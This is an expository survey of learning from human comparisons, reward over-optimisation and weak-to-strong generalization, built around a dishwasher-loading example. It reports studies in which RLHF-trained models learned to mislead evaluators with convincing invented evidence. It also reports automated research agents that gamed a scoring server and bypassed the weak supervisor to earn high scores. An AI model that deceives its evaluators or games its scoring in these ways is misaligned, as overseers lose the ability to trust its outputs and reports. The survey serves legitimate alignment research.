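People can judge many things that they cannot do. Someone who might never think of a better way to load a dishwasher could still pick the better of two loaded racks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability. People compare samples of work, often the learner's own, and the learner infers from their choices what to aim for. The guarantees then depend on which samples people have compared and how well they can judge them, rather than on how well anyone performs the task.

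### From backflips to summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot whose body is nothing like a person's. Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. Collect comparisons. A person watches two clips of the learner, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
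2. Fit a reward model. A neural network learns to give higher totals to the clips that people chose, using the same Bradley–Terry model as T-REX.
3. Optimise. The learner practises to increase the reward that the network predicts.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do consecutive backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 human comparisons that took less than an hour. Nobody had demonstrated a backflip or written a score for one. On simulated robot tasks that did have a known score, a learner trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the score itself.

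T-REX learns from a fixed set of recordings, whereas here people keep comparing the learner's latest behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the learner sometimes behaved bizarrely. On Pong, for example, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley could go on forever.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the approach to language models. They used Reddit posts that came with a short summary by the person who wrote the post. Paid labellers made 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter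 model trained on the comparisons tended to write longer summaries, but after a correction for length, labellers still preferred them to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

A perfect copy of the people who wrote the summaries would win 50% of the time, so a guarantee relative to these demonstrators could ensure no more than a 50% win rate. A win rate also doesn't show how much better the winner is. When labellers instead rated each summary from 1 to 7, they gave the top mark to 45% of the summaries from the larger model trained on comparisons and 23% of the human-written ones.

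### Guarantees against any policy that the data cover

Theorems about learning from comparisons typically have the form

J(learner) ≥ J(π) − C(π)·ε.

The inequality holds for every policy π at once. The number ε measures how precisely the comparisons determine the reward. C(π) measures how poorly the data cover what π would do, so it is small if people have compared many outcomes like those of π. The learner is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well. If the comparisons include racks loaded by the owner, a caterer and the robot, π can be the caterer's policy.

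Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound of this kind for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. In the simplest case, ε is proportional to √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of comparisons and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves ε.

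The constant in front can be large because it includes the factor 2 + e^b + e^(−b), where b is a limit on the size of the reward. This factor is about 5 if b is 1 and about 150 if b is 5. When one rack is far better than another, almost everyone picks it, so it is hard to estimate from their answers how much better it is.

Zhu and colleagues define coverage using the differences in features between the two items in each comparison. If both racks in every pair hold the same number of bowls, no number of comparisons can reveal what a bowl is worth. C(π) then grows without limit for a policy that loads more bowls than the reference rack, so the guarantee doesn't limit how far the learner can fall short of that policy.

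A better algorithm wouldn't remove this dependence on coverage. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on their margin by more than a constant factor in the worst case. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound, also dependent on coverage, for every method that learns only from comparisons of the starting model's outputs. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) finds that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the data cover the features well and the reward is linear in those features. It warns that its bounds may miss risks that arise when human preferences are more complicated.

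### Choosing the policy with the best lower bound

Zhu and colleagues get their guarantee from pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the best lower bound on its return instead of the best estimate. Suppose that, with high probability, the estimated return of every policy π is within C(π)·ε of the true one. Let L(π) be the estimate minus C(π)·ε. The learner picks the policy with the highest L, and then

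J(learner) ≥ L(learner) ≥ L(π) ≥ J(π) − 2C(π)·ε.

The first step holds because L is a lower bound, and the second because the learner chose the policy with the highest L. The last step holds because the estimate for π can be too low by as much as C(π)·ε, and L subtracts the same amount again. Absorbing the 2 into ε gives the general form above.

The result does not depend on the learner's own coverage. If the learner picked the policy with the highest estimate, the margin would be (C(π) + C(learner))·ε, and C(learner) could be very large, because a policy that few comparisons cover is more likely to have an inflated estimate. Zhu and colleagues give an example with only four actions in which a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. The pessimistic learner's shortfall shrinks in proportion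 to 1/√n.

Pessimism can also make the learner pass over a better policy. Suppose the robot is considering two new ways to load the dishwasher, and scores each by how many more clean dishes it gives than the usual way. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the margin of error is 30 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons that include the arrangement, and that both estimates happen to be exactly right:

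| Arrangement | True gain | Comparisons | Estimated gain | Margin of error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowls tilted | 4 | 900 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Bowls in a ring | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The pessimistic robot tilts the bowls and gives up 6 clean dishes a night, but the theorem still holds. It guarantees a gain of at least 4 − 2 × 1 = 2 when the comparison is the tilted bowls. When the comparison is the ring, the guarantee is only 10 − 2 × 10 = −10, which the robot would satisfy even if it made things much worse than before. This second guarantee is useless, even though the ring is the better policy, the data include it, and the robot has estimated it correctly.

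In this case, more data would solve the problem quickly. Ten further comparisons of the ring would reduce its margin of error to 6.9. If the estimate stayed at 10, its lower bound would rise to 3.1, and the robot would switch.

Another arrangement, with pans stacked on the glasses, loses 15 dishes. It appeared in one comparison and won by luck, so its estimated gain is 12, with a margin of error of 30. A robot that chose by estimated gain alone would pick this arrangement. A pessimistic robot would reject it because its lower bound is −18.

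The guarantee compares the learner with any policy, but the data may cover only policies that resemble the demonstrators. If all the racks in the comparisons came from the owner or from a robot that imitates the owner, C(π) is small only for policies close to the owner's. A much better policy will often have a large C(π) because it produces racks that nobody has compared. The demonstrator therefore still determines which policies the guarantee is useful for, even though the formula doesn't include the demonstrator.

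Pessimism can also fail when the data fit too many possible rewards. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes one set of possible rewards for which a pessimistic rule works and another for which it fails. In the second case, the rule may have no safe choice because no response is right under every reward that fits the data.

### Optimising the reward model too hard

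Most systems trained on comparisons don't compute lower bounds. They optimise an estimated reward and add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens as this penalty gets weaker. Labellers liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less after heavier optimisation, although the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

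The reward model learned from one distribution of outputs, and optimisation moves the policy to another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that high accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore does not guarantee good results after optimisation.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case. The numbers here are illustrative. A model gives a good output 99% of the time and one of 1,000 bad outputs the remaining 1%. The true score is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, but the reward model gives the good output 0 and each bad one +1. On the model's ordinary outputs, the reward model overestimates the score by only 0.02 on average, so it looks accurate. Optimisation multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βr), where r is its predicted reward and β is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales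 the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 10, each bad output becomes about 22,000 times more likely relative to the good one, and the optimised model gives a bad output 99.6% of the time.

Labelling more of the model's ordinary outputs is a slow way to fix this. Suppose each expert label corrects the reward model only for the output the expert saw. The formulas of Dandapanthula and colleagues then imply at least a 95% chance that, even after about 187,000 labels, the optimised model still gives bad outputs more than 70% of the time. They propose drawing the outputs to label from a different distribution, the "envelope", which gives more weight to outputs that some plausible reward would make common after optimisation. About 20,000 labels are then enough to find every bad output with 95% probability.

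Dandapanthula and colleagues' general bound on regret is the product of the strength of optimisation, a coverage factor and the reward model's error on the labelled distribution. The envelope minimises the worst-case coverage factor. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of the user, labelling outputs from the envelope reduced exploitation of the reward model's errors, while labelling ordinary outputs did not. The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the reward model, and they accept that this usually can't be verified.

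Over-optimisation can happen without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs cases where the loss grows in proportion to √N times the reward model's error, so drawing four times as many answers doubles the loss. The proof relies on an answer that the model writes with probability at least 3/N. For example, an answer that the model writes 3% of the time will appear among 100 samples about 95% of the time, and if the reward model overrates it enough, best-of-N will return it.

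The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that this penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimisation when the learner has only a fixed set of comparisons, and they use a chi-squared penalty instead. If the learner makes an answer 1,000 times more likely, the KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that ratio (about 7), while the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. The change takes one line of code in a common training method and has the effect of pessimism. The resulting guarantee depends on how well the data cover the comparator, rather than every policy the learner might try.

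A model can lose coverage even when the reward is exactly right. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define a model's response coverage as the average number of attempts it needs to produce one of the best answers. If it needs six on average for some question, 20 samples will miss the best answers only 2.6% of the time. They construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average, but a standard training method makes the best answer exponentially rare even though the average reward keeps rising. Progress then stalls because the learner trains on its own answers and almost never produces the one it needs to reinforce.

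A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this collapse, because the penalty has to be weak for the learner to improve much. Huang, Jiang and colleagues show that it helps to measure the penalty from the most recent policy instead, updating this reference throughout training. The penalty can then be strong at every stage without keeping the learner close to its starting point. An engineer who monitored only whether the learner was beating its starting point would see steady improvement during the collapse.

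### What the raters prefer

In these theorems, J is the score that best explains the raters' choices. Whether it is also the true reward depends on the kind of mistakes the raters make.

Random mistakes average out, as they do in a vote among demonstrators. If each rater independently picks the worse of two racks 30% of the time, the majority of 101 answers is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The reward model still has to allow for these mistakes. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, a rater would choose a clip whose total reward is 10 points lower only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a single careless click can distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which raises the predicted chance of a wrong choice to about one in 20.

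Systematic mistakes don't average out. If every rater overlooks wear on the glaze, a million comparisons will establish very precisely that wear on the glaze doesn't matter. Let b(π) be the amount by which raters overrate a policy, so that its true return is J(π) − b(π). Substituting this into the guarantee gives

true return of learner ≥ true return of π − C(π)·ε − (b(learner) − b(π)).

More comparisons reduce ε but leave the last term unchanged. Suppose raters score one arrangement at 90 when its true value is 88, and another at 95 when its true value is 70 because it ruins the glaze. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect coverage, the robot will choose the second arrangement because its score is 5 points higher, although its true value is 18 points lower.

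The last term would do no harm if raters overrated every policy equally. But optimisation selects for policies that raters score highly, and a policy can score highly because it is good or because it is overrated. Pessimism doesn't fix this, because it puts a lower bound on the raters' score rather than on the policy's true performance.

It can be hard to tell whether a bias comes from the raters or from the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to make small edits that improved a summary. When the improved version was shorter, other people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. The reward model was therefore more biased towards length than people were. Further comparisons could correct this difference, but not a bias towards length that the labellers shared.

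### Testing whether approval brings correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested on two tasks with known correct answers whether training on human approval makes a model correct more often or only more convincing. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

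For the questions, they trained with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators, who had relied on a few simple tests of their own in a pilot study.

They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs, without telling them whether the output came from before or after training. The evaluators had 3 minutes for an answer and 10 minutes for a program, and earned more when they were right. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose:

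| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Its wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled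 people much less often. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than a fault in the training algorithm, caused the problem.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found serious problems with the setup. The training program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which by their estimate made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't have recognised a right answer. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

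Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward, giving both the learner and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the missing information, accuracy stayed close to chance. But the predicted reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so the original pattern may also have depended on the older model.

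According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. This reply has some merit, since nobody can check a long passage thoroughly in three minutes. But the original paper did not mention these limits and presented the setup as ordinary practice, although an engineer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the passage from both models.

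Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They did not retrain the model for the programming task, where the training code cut off roughly a third of the problems, a less severe fault. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The original study is therefore still good evidence that people can become worse at judging a model after training, but weak evidence about how often this happens in well-run training.

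Both experiments with the general reward fit the formula for overrated policies. Without the passage, a reward model can only score an argument by how it sounds, so a wrong answer with a good argument is heavily overrated. With the passage, correct answers earn reward more reliably. Chandna and colleagues could fix the problem by supplying the missing evidence because it already existed. Judges who get help from other AI systems may find more of the existing evidence, but they can't find evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as the wear on the glaze that the dishwasher's owner won't see for another five years.

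## Weak-to-strong experiments and the performance gap recovered

To measure how well a learner does when its supervisors are wrong, someone has to know the right answers. This makes it hard to study people supervising a system that is better than they are, because they often cannot check its work. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got around this by replacing the people with a small language model. They worked at OpenAI and used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. For each task, they did the following:

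1. Train a small model on correct answers, then use it to label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

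If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. PGR is 0 for a student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and 1 for a student that does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

PGR remains informative after the learner has passed its supervisor. In the dishwasher example, the owner scores 60 and the robot 85. If the same robot would have scored 90 with a teacher who knew the right place for every dish, PGR is 25/30, or 0.83. After the faulty update lowers the robot's score to 60, PGR is 0, although the robot still meets the floor of 58. A PGR of 1 means that the robot has reached its ceiling, the score it would get after learning from correct answers, not that it is as good as possible. The caterer's score of 98 doesn't affect that ceiling.

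PGR is also unreliable when the supervisor's score is close to the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60 and the ceiling is 61, a student that scores 60.5 has a PGR of 0.5, but overestimating the student's score by one point would raise its PGR to 1.5.

### Three tasks with different results

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. The language tasks were 22 sets of two-choice questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and whether a review is positive. On these tasks, plain training on the weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the student was vastly larger than its supervisor, and often more than 50% for the largest students.

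In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap.

The third task was reward modelling, where the student predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is the most worrying result, because learning from human comparisons depends on the reward model. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain training on human judgments will probably work poorly for systems well above human level.

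Methods that helped on one task often did little on another. Moving up in small steps, with each model labelling examples for a slightly larger one, helped in chess but gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, raised PGR in reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

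### Letting the student disagree

With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly would reproduce every error in them, and PGR would be zero. Real training stops long before that, but the students still copied some errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 in reward modelling, but finding the peak requires correct answers.

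Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, explains the simplest version as averaging the supervisor's label with the student's current answer, after rounding that answer to a firm "yes" or "no". Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the student leans towards "yes". With equal weights, the student's training target is (30% + 100%)/2 = 65%, so the target favours "yes" although the supervisor's label favoured "no".

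On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than plain training. EleutherAI used a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with eight billion, and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21, but the improvement was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict the original result, since Burns and colleagues also found little effect at about these sizes.

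The confidence loss works only if the student's existing knowledge is better than the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor is right and the student is wrong, the same average moves the target towards the wrong answer. A robot trained this way could learn to ignore an owner who correctly objects to a new way of stacking the bowls.

### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

A student can't learn much from a supervisor that makes the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring how similar their mistakes were before training.

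Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. If they are both right or both wrong on 91%, their agreement is halfway between 82% and 100%, which gives a similarity of (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities.

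Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained less when their mistakes were more similar to the supervisor's (correlation −0.85). The correlation weakened to −0.35 after adjusting for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, so much of it reflects differences in accuracy. Goel and colleagues accept that this doesn't establish a cause. Testing for one would require making a model's mistakes less similar without changing its ability.

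They also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, each generation of models may have less to learn from labels produced by other models. Shared mistakes also make AI help in checking answers less reliable, because the checker is more likely to overlook errors it would make itself.

### Choosing the two ends of the scale

Goel and colleagues found that the ceiling is not a true maximum. In their experiments, the supervisor was right on some questions that the student got wrong even after training on correct answers. These are their average accuracies:

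| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers (the usual ceiling) | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the ceiling model gets right | 89.2% |

These averages give a PGR of 3.3/7.1, or about 0.46. If the ceiling is instead everything that at least one of the two models gets right, PGR falls to 3.3/10, or 0.33.

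A strong student may outperform its supervisor before any training, and PGR counts this as part of the recovered gap. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) therefore measures improvement from the untrained student's score instead. In one of its tests, on general-knowledge questions, the supervisor scored 43.1%, the untrained student 73.8% and the ceiling model 81.2%. Plain training on weak labels brought the student to 74.7%. This gives a PGR of 0.83, but the untrained student already had a PGR of 0.81. Training closed only 12% of the gap between the untrained student and the ceiling model.

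Their own method raised this figure to 96%. It trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each label is correct, and keeps only the labels the network rates most likely to be correct. In one of eight such tests, the student did significantly better than one trained on correct answers, so the figure can exceed 100%. But the method needs correct answers from a related dataset to train the network, and it works less well when the type of task changes.

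### How people differ from small models

Burns and colleagues list two main ways in which their experiment may be easier than having humans supervise stronger models. One is that large language models learn from human text, so they are very good at predicting what people will say. A student supervised by people may therefore easily learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the correct one. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. With human supervisors, more capable students might instead copy more errors, especially systematic ones, such as raters overlooking wear on the glaze.

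The other difference is that the students had probably already seen people do similar tasks well. Simple science questions and their answers are common on the internet, so the weak labels may only have had to draw out knowledge that the student already had. Nobody has written down superhuman answers for a model to learn from. Burns and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this with image models that had originally learned only from unlabelled pictures. They then trained these students on labels from AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier, and the students far outperformed it.

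Burns and colleagues also didn't train another system to maximise the students' predictions of preferences, which is the stage at which a weak reward model can do most harm. They measured only how accurate those predictions were. A reward model with a high PGR could still fail under the kind of heavy optimisation that made summaries worse. Burns and colleagues suggest testing the analogy more directly by having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models.

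### The automated study of April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had recovered almost the entire performance gap on one task. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used two openly available models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat (half a billion parameters) supervising Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion). The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

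Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. They chose their own experiments, shared results and code, and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents that weren't given different starting directions soon settled on similar ideas, but still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

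One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, shows how a student can improve without more correct labels. It searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones, and gives more weight to examples where this pattern agrees with the supervisor. It then adjusts the student so that its choices are confident and stay the same when the two replies swap places. Requiring the same choice in either order corrects a student that prefers whichever reply comes first, but not one that always prefers the longer reply, because that preference doesn't depend on their order.

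The comparison between the agents and the researchers is uneven, since the researchers tuned existing methods by hand while the agents had far more working time and unlimited submissions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the unlimited submissions in effect let the agents use the test data to choose methods. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so 0.97 is probably somewhat optimistic.

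Tests on other tasks are therefore better evidence. The researchers applied the agents' two best methods to mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Anthropic says the coding score is still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

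The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. If the technical report is right, the trial did not test the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's preferences well enough for the method to correct the labels.

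Some entries earned high scores without solving the problem. In mathematics and coding, agents found patterns in the datasets that revealed many of the answers, or obtained answers by bypassing the weak supervisor. Others exploited the scoring server's feedback, for example by keeping the luckiest of many training runs. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The methods that exploited dataset patterns also did well on different test data meant to reveal overfitting, so a high PGR did not rule out a shortcut.

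### What PGR needs

Calculating PGR requires correct answers to score the supervisor and the student, and to train the ceiling model. Those answers don't exist when people are the weak supervisors on a task beyond their ability. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they checked against correct answers many times while developing their methods. To limit the resulting bias, they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks.

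The supervisor's own labels can't replace correct labels for measuring the student's accuracy. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. A student that copies every answer agrees with the person 100% of the time and has a PGR of 0. A student that gets everything right agrees 60% of the time, but so does a student that gets 20 of the person's 60 correct answers right and copies all 40 mistakes, which makes it 20% accurate. An agreement rate of 60% is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 20% to 100%.

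A method's PGR on tasks with known answers may not predict its PGR elsewhere. In the April study, the best method's PGR fell by half between one task with known answers and another. EleutherAI points out that even if a model generalises as intended, someone has to confirm it with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Theorists have found conditions that guarantee a student will beat its supervisor, but these conditions have to hold in the case at hand.

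If a computer program can check the answers, the weak supervisor doesn't have to set the target. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) train students on problems such as mathematics, where the program decides which answers earn reward. The weak supervisor is a smaller model, and they use it only to strengthen certain parts of each training update, based on how that model changed during its own training. A poor supervisor may slow the student down, but it doesn't change which answers earn reward. Students reached the smaller model's level with 33–67% fewer updates than a standard method needed, and then surpassed that level.

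### Measuring against a perfect score

A follow-up in August 2026 used a scale that does not need a ceiling model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and revealing private information. For each benchmark, they calculated

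headroom closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model).

If the untrained model scores 60 out of 100 and the trained one scores 70, training has closed 10 of the 40 points of headroom, or 25%. If the supervisor scored 60 and the ceiling were 80, the same trained model would have a PGR of 50%. The new scale also starts from the untrained model's score, so it excludes ability the model already had.

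For each kind of behaviour, Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90% of the headroom on three benchmarks and none on a fourth would have an ordinary average of 67.5% but a geometric mean of zero. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

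An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives results ranging from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a stated goal. The 26% is hard to interpret because the agents may have missed a better method, or it may be close to the most a two-billion-parameter model can achieve. A ceiling model would help to separate these explanations because, unlike a perfect score, it reflects what the model can learn.

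The best methods also improved results on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise their proposals. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the headroom on average, against 20% for the average human proposal. But the agents' best method scored only 20% better than the best human proposal. The agents' result is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison with the researchers as direct.

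Even a perfect score depends on someone's decision about what counts as good behaviour. If a benchmark rewards answers that merely sound honest, a model can get a perfect score and remain deceptive. Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth testing.

In one experiment, the model directing the training was slightly weaker than the one it trained. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the headroom, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The score came from Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations. Chen and colleagues used Petri as an independent check in the main experiments,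 but here Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score directly. The 65% therefore needs to be confirmed on a test that wasn't used in the training.

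## What weak-to-strong theorems guarantee

An engineer without correct answers cannot calculate PGR, but may still be able to prove that a student has outperformed its supervisor. The best-known proofs use the misfit, which measures how much the trained student's answers differ from the supervisor's labels, so calculating it doesn't require correct answers. But to guarantee an improvement, the proofs also need an assumption about the correct answers, and the guarantee can fail if that assumption is wrong.

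### Misfit as a guaranteed gain

Suppose the owner guesses how many dishes in each load will come out clean, and the robot learns to predict those guesses. The owner guesses 3 too high for full racks and 3 too low for half-empty ones. On good days the owner also adds 4 to the guess, and on bad days subtracts 4. If both kinds of rack and both kinds of day are equally common and independent, the average squared error of the guesses is 3² + 4² = 25.

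The robot can see how full the rack is but not the owner's mood, so it learns the owner's average guess for each kind of rack. The effects of mood cancel out, but the robot still guesses 3 too high for full racks and 3 too low for half-empty ones. Its squared error is 9, and its misfit with the owner's guesses is 16. The robot's squared error is exactly the owner's squared error minus the misfit.

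Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this:

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit.

All three quantities are average squared differences. The theorem requires the student's class of functions to contain the correct one (realizability) and to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in it. The student must also be the function in the class closest to the supervisor's labels, but the supervisor's errors can take any form.

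The proof treats functions as points and defines the squared distance between two functions as their average squared difference. Let f be the correct function, g the supervisor and s the student, and let ⟨a, b⟩ be the average product of a and b.

1. Draw a straight line from s to f. Both ends are in the class and the class is convex, so every point s + t(f − s) on the line is in it too.
2. No point on the line is closer to g than s is, so ‖g − s − t(f − s)‖² ≥ ‖g − s‖². Expanding this and dividing by t gives 2⟨g − s, f − s⟩ ≤ t‖f − s‖².
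3. This holds however small t is, so ⟨g − s, f − s⟩ ≤ 0. The angle at s is therefore at least 90 degrees.
4. Expanding the supervisor's error gives ‖g − f‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² − 2⟨g − s, f − s⟩. The last term cannot reduce the total, so the supervisor's error is at least the misfit plus the student's error.

If the angle is exactly 90 degrees, this is Pythagoras' theorem. The kitchen example is a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5.

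The class is convex if the engineer keeps most of a network fixed and trains only its last linear layer, which is a common way to adapt a large model. Realizability is harder to justify. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a class whose best function has a small squared error ε, but the bound then gains a term of order √ε. An ε of 0.01 can therefore add on the order of 0.1 to the bound. Learning from n labels adds further terms that shrink only with the fourth root of n, so halving them requires 16 times as many labels.

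In their experiments, the gain was close to the misfit. They suggest choosing the supervisor whose error minus the misfit is smallest. But the engineer needs some correct answers to estimate each supervisor's error, so can't choose from misfit alone.

### Beyond squared error and convex classes

Squared error suits predictions of quantities, but language models mostly choose between answers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) showed that the same geometric argument works for Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. The KL divergence differs from the usual training loss for classifiers only by a constant that depends on the task.

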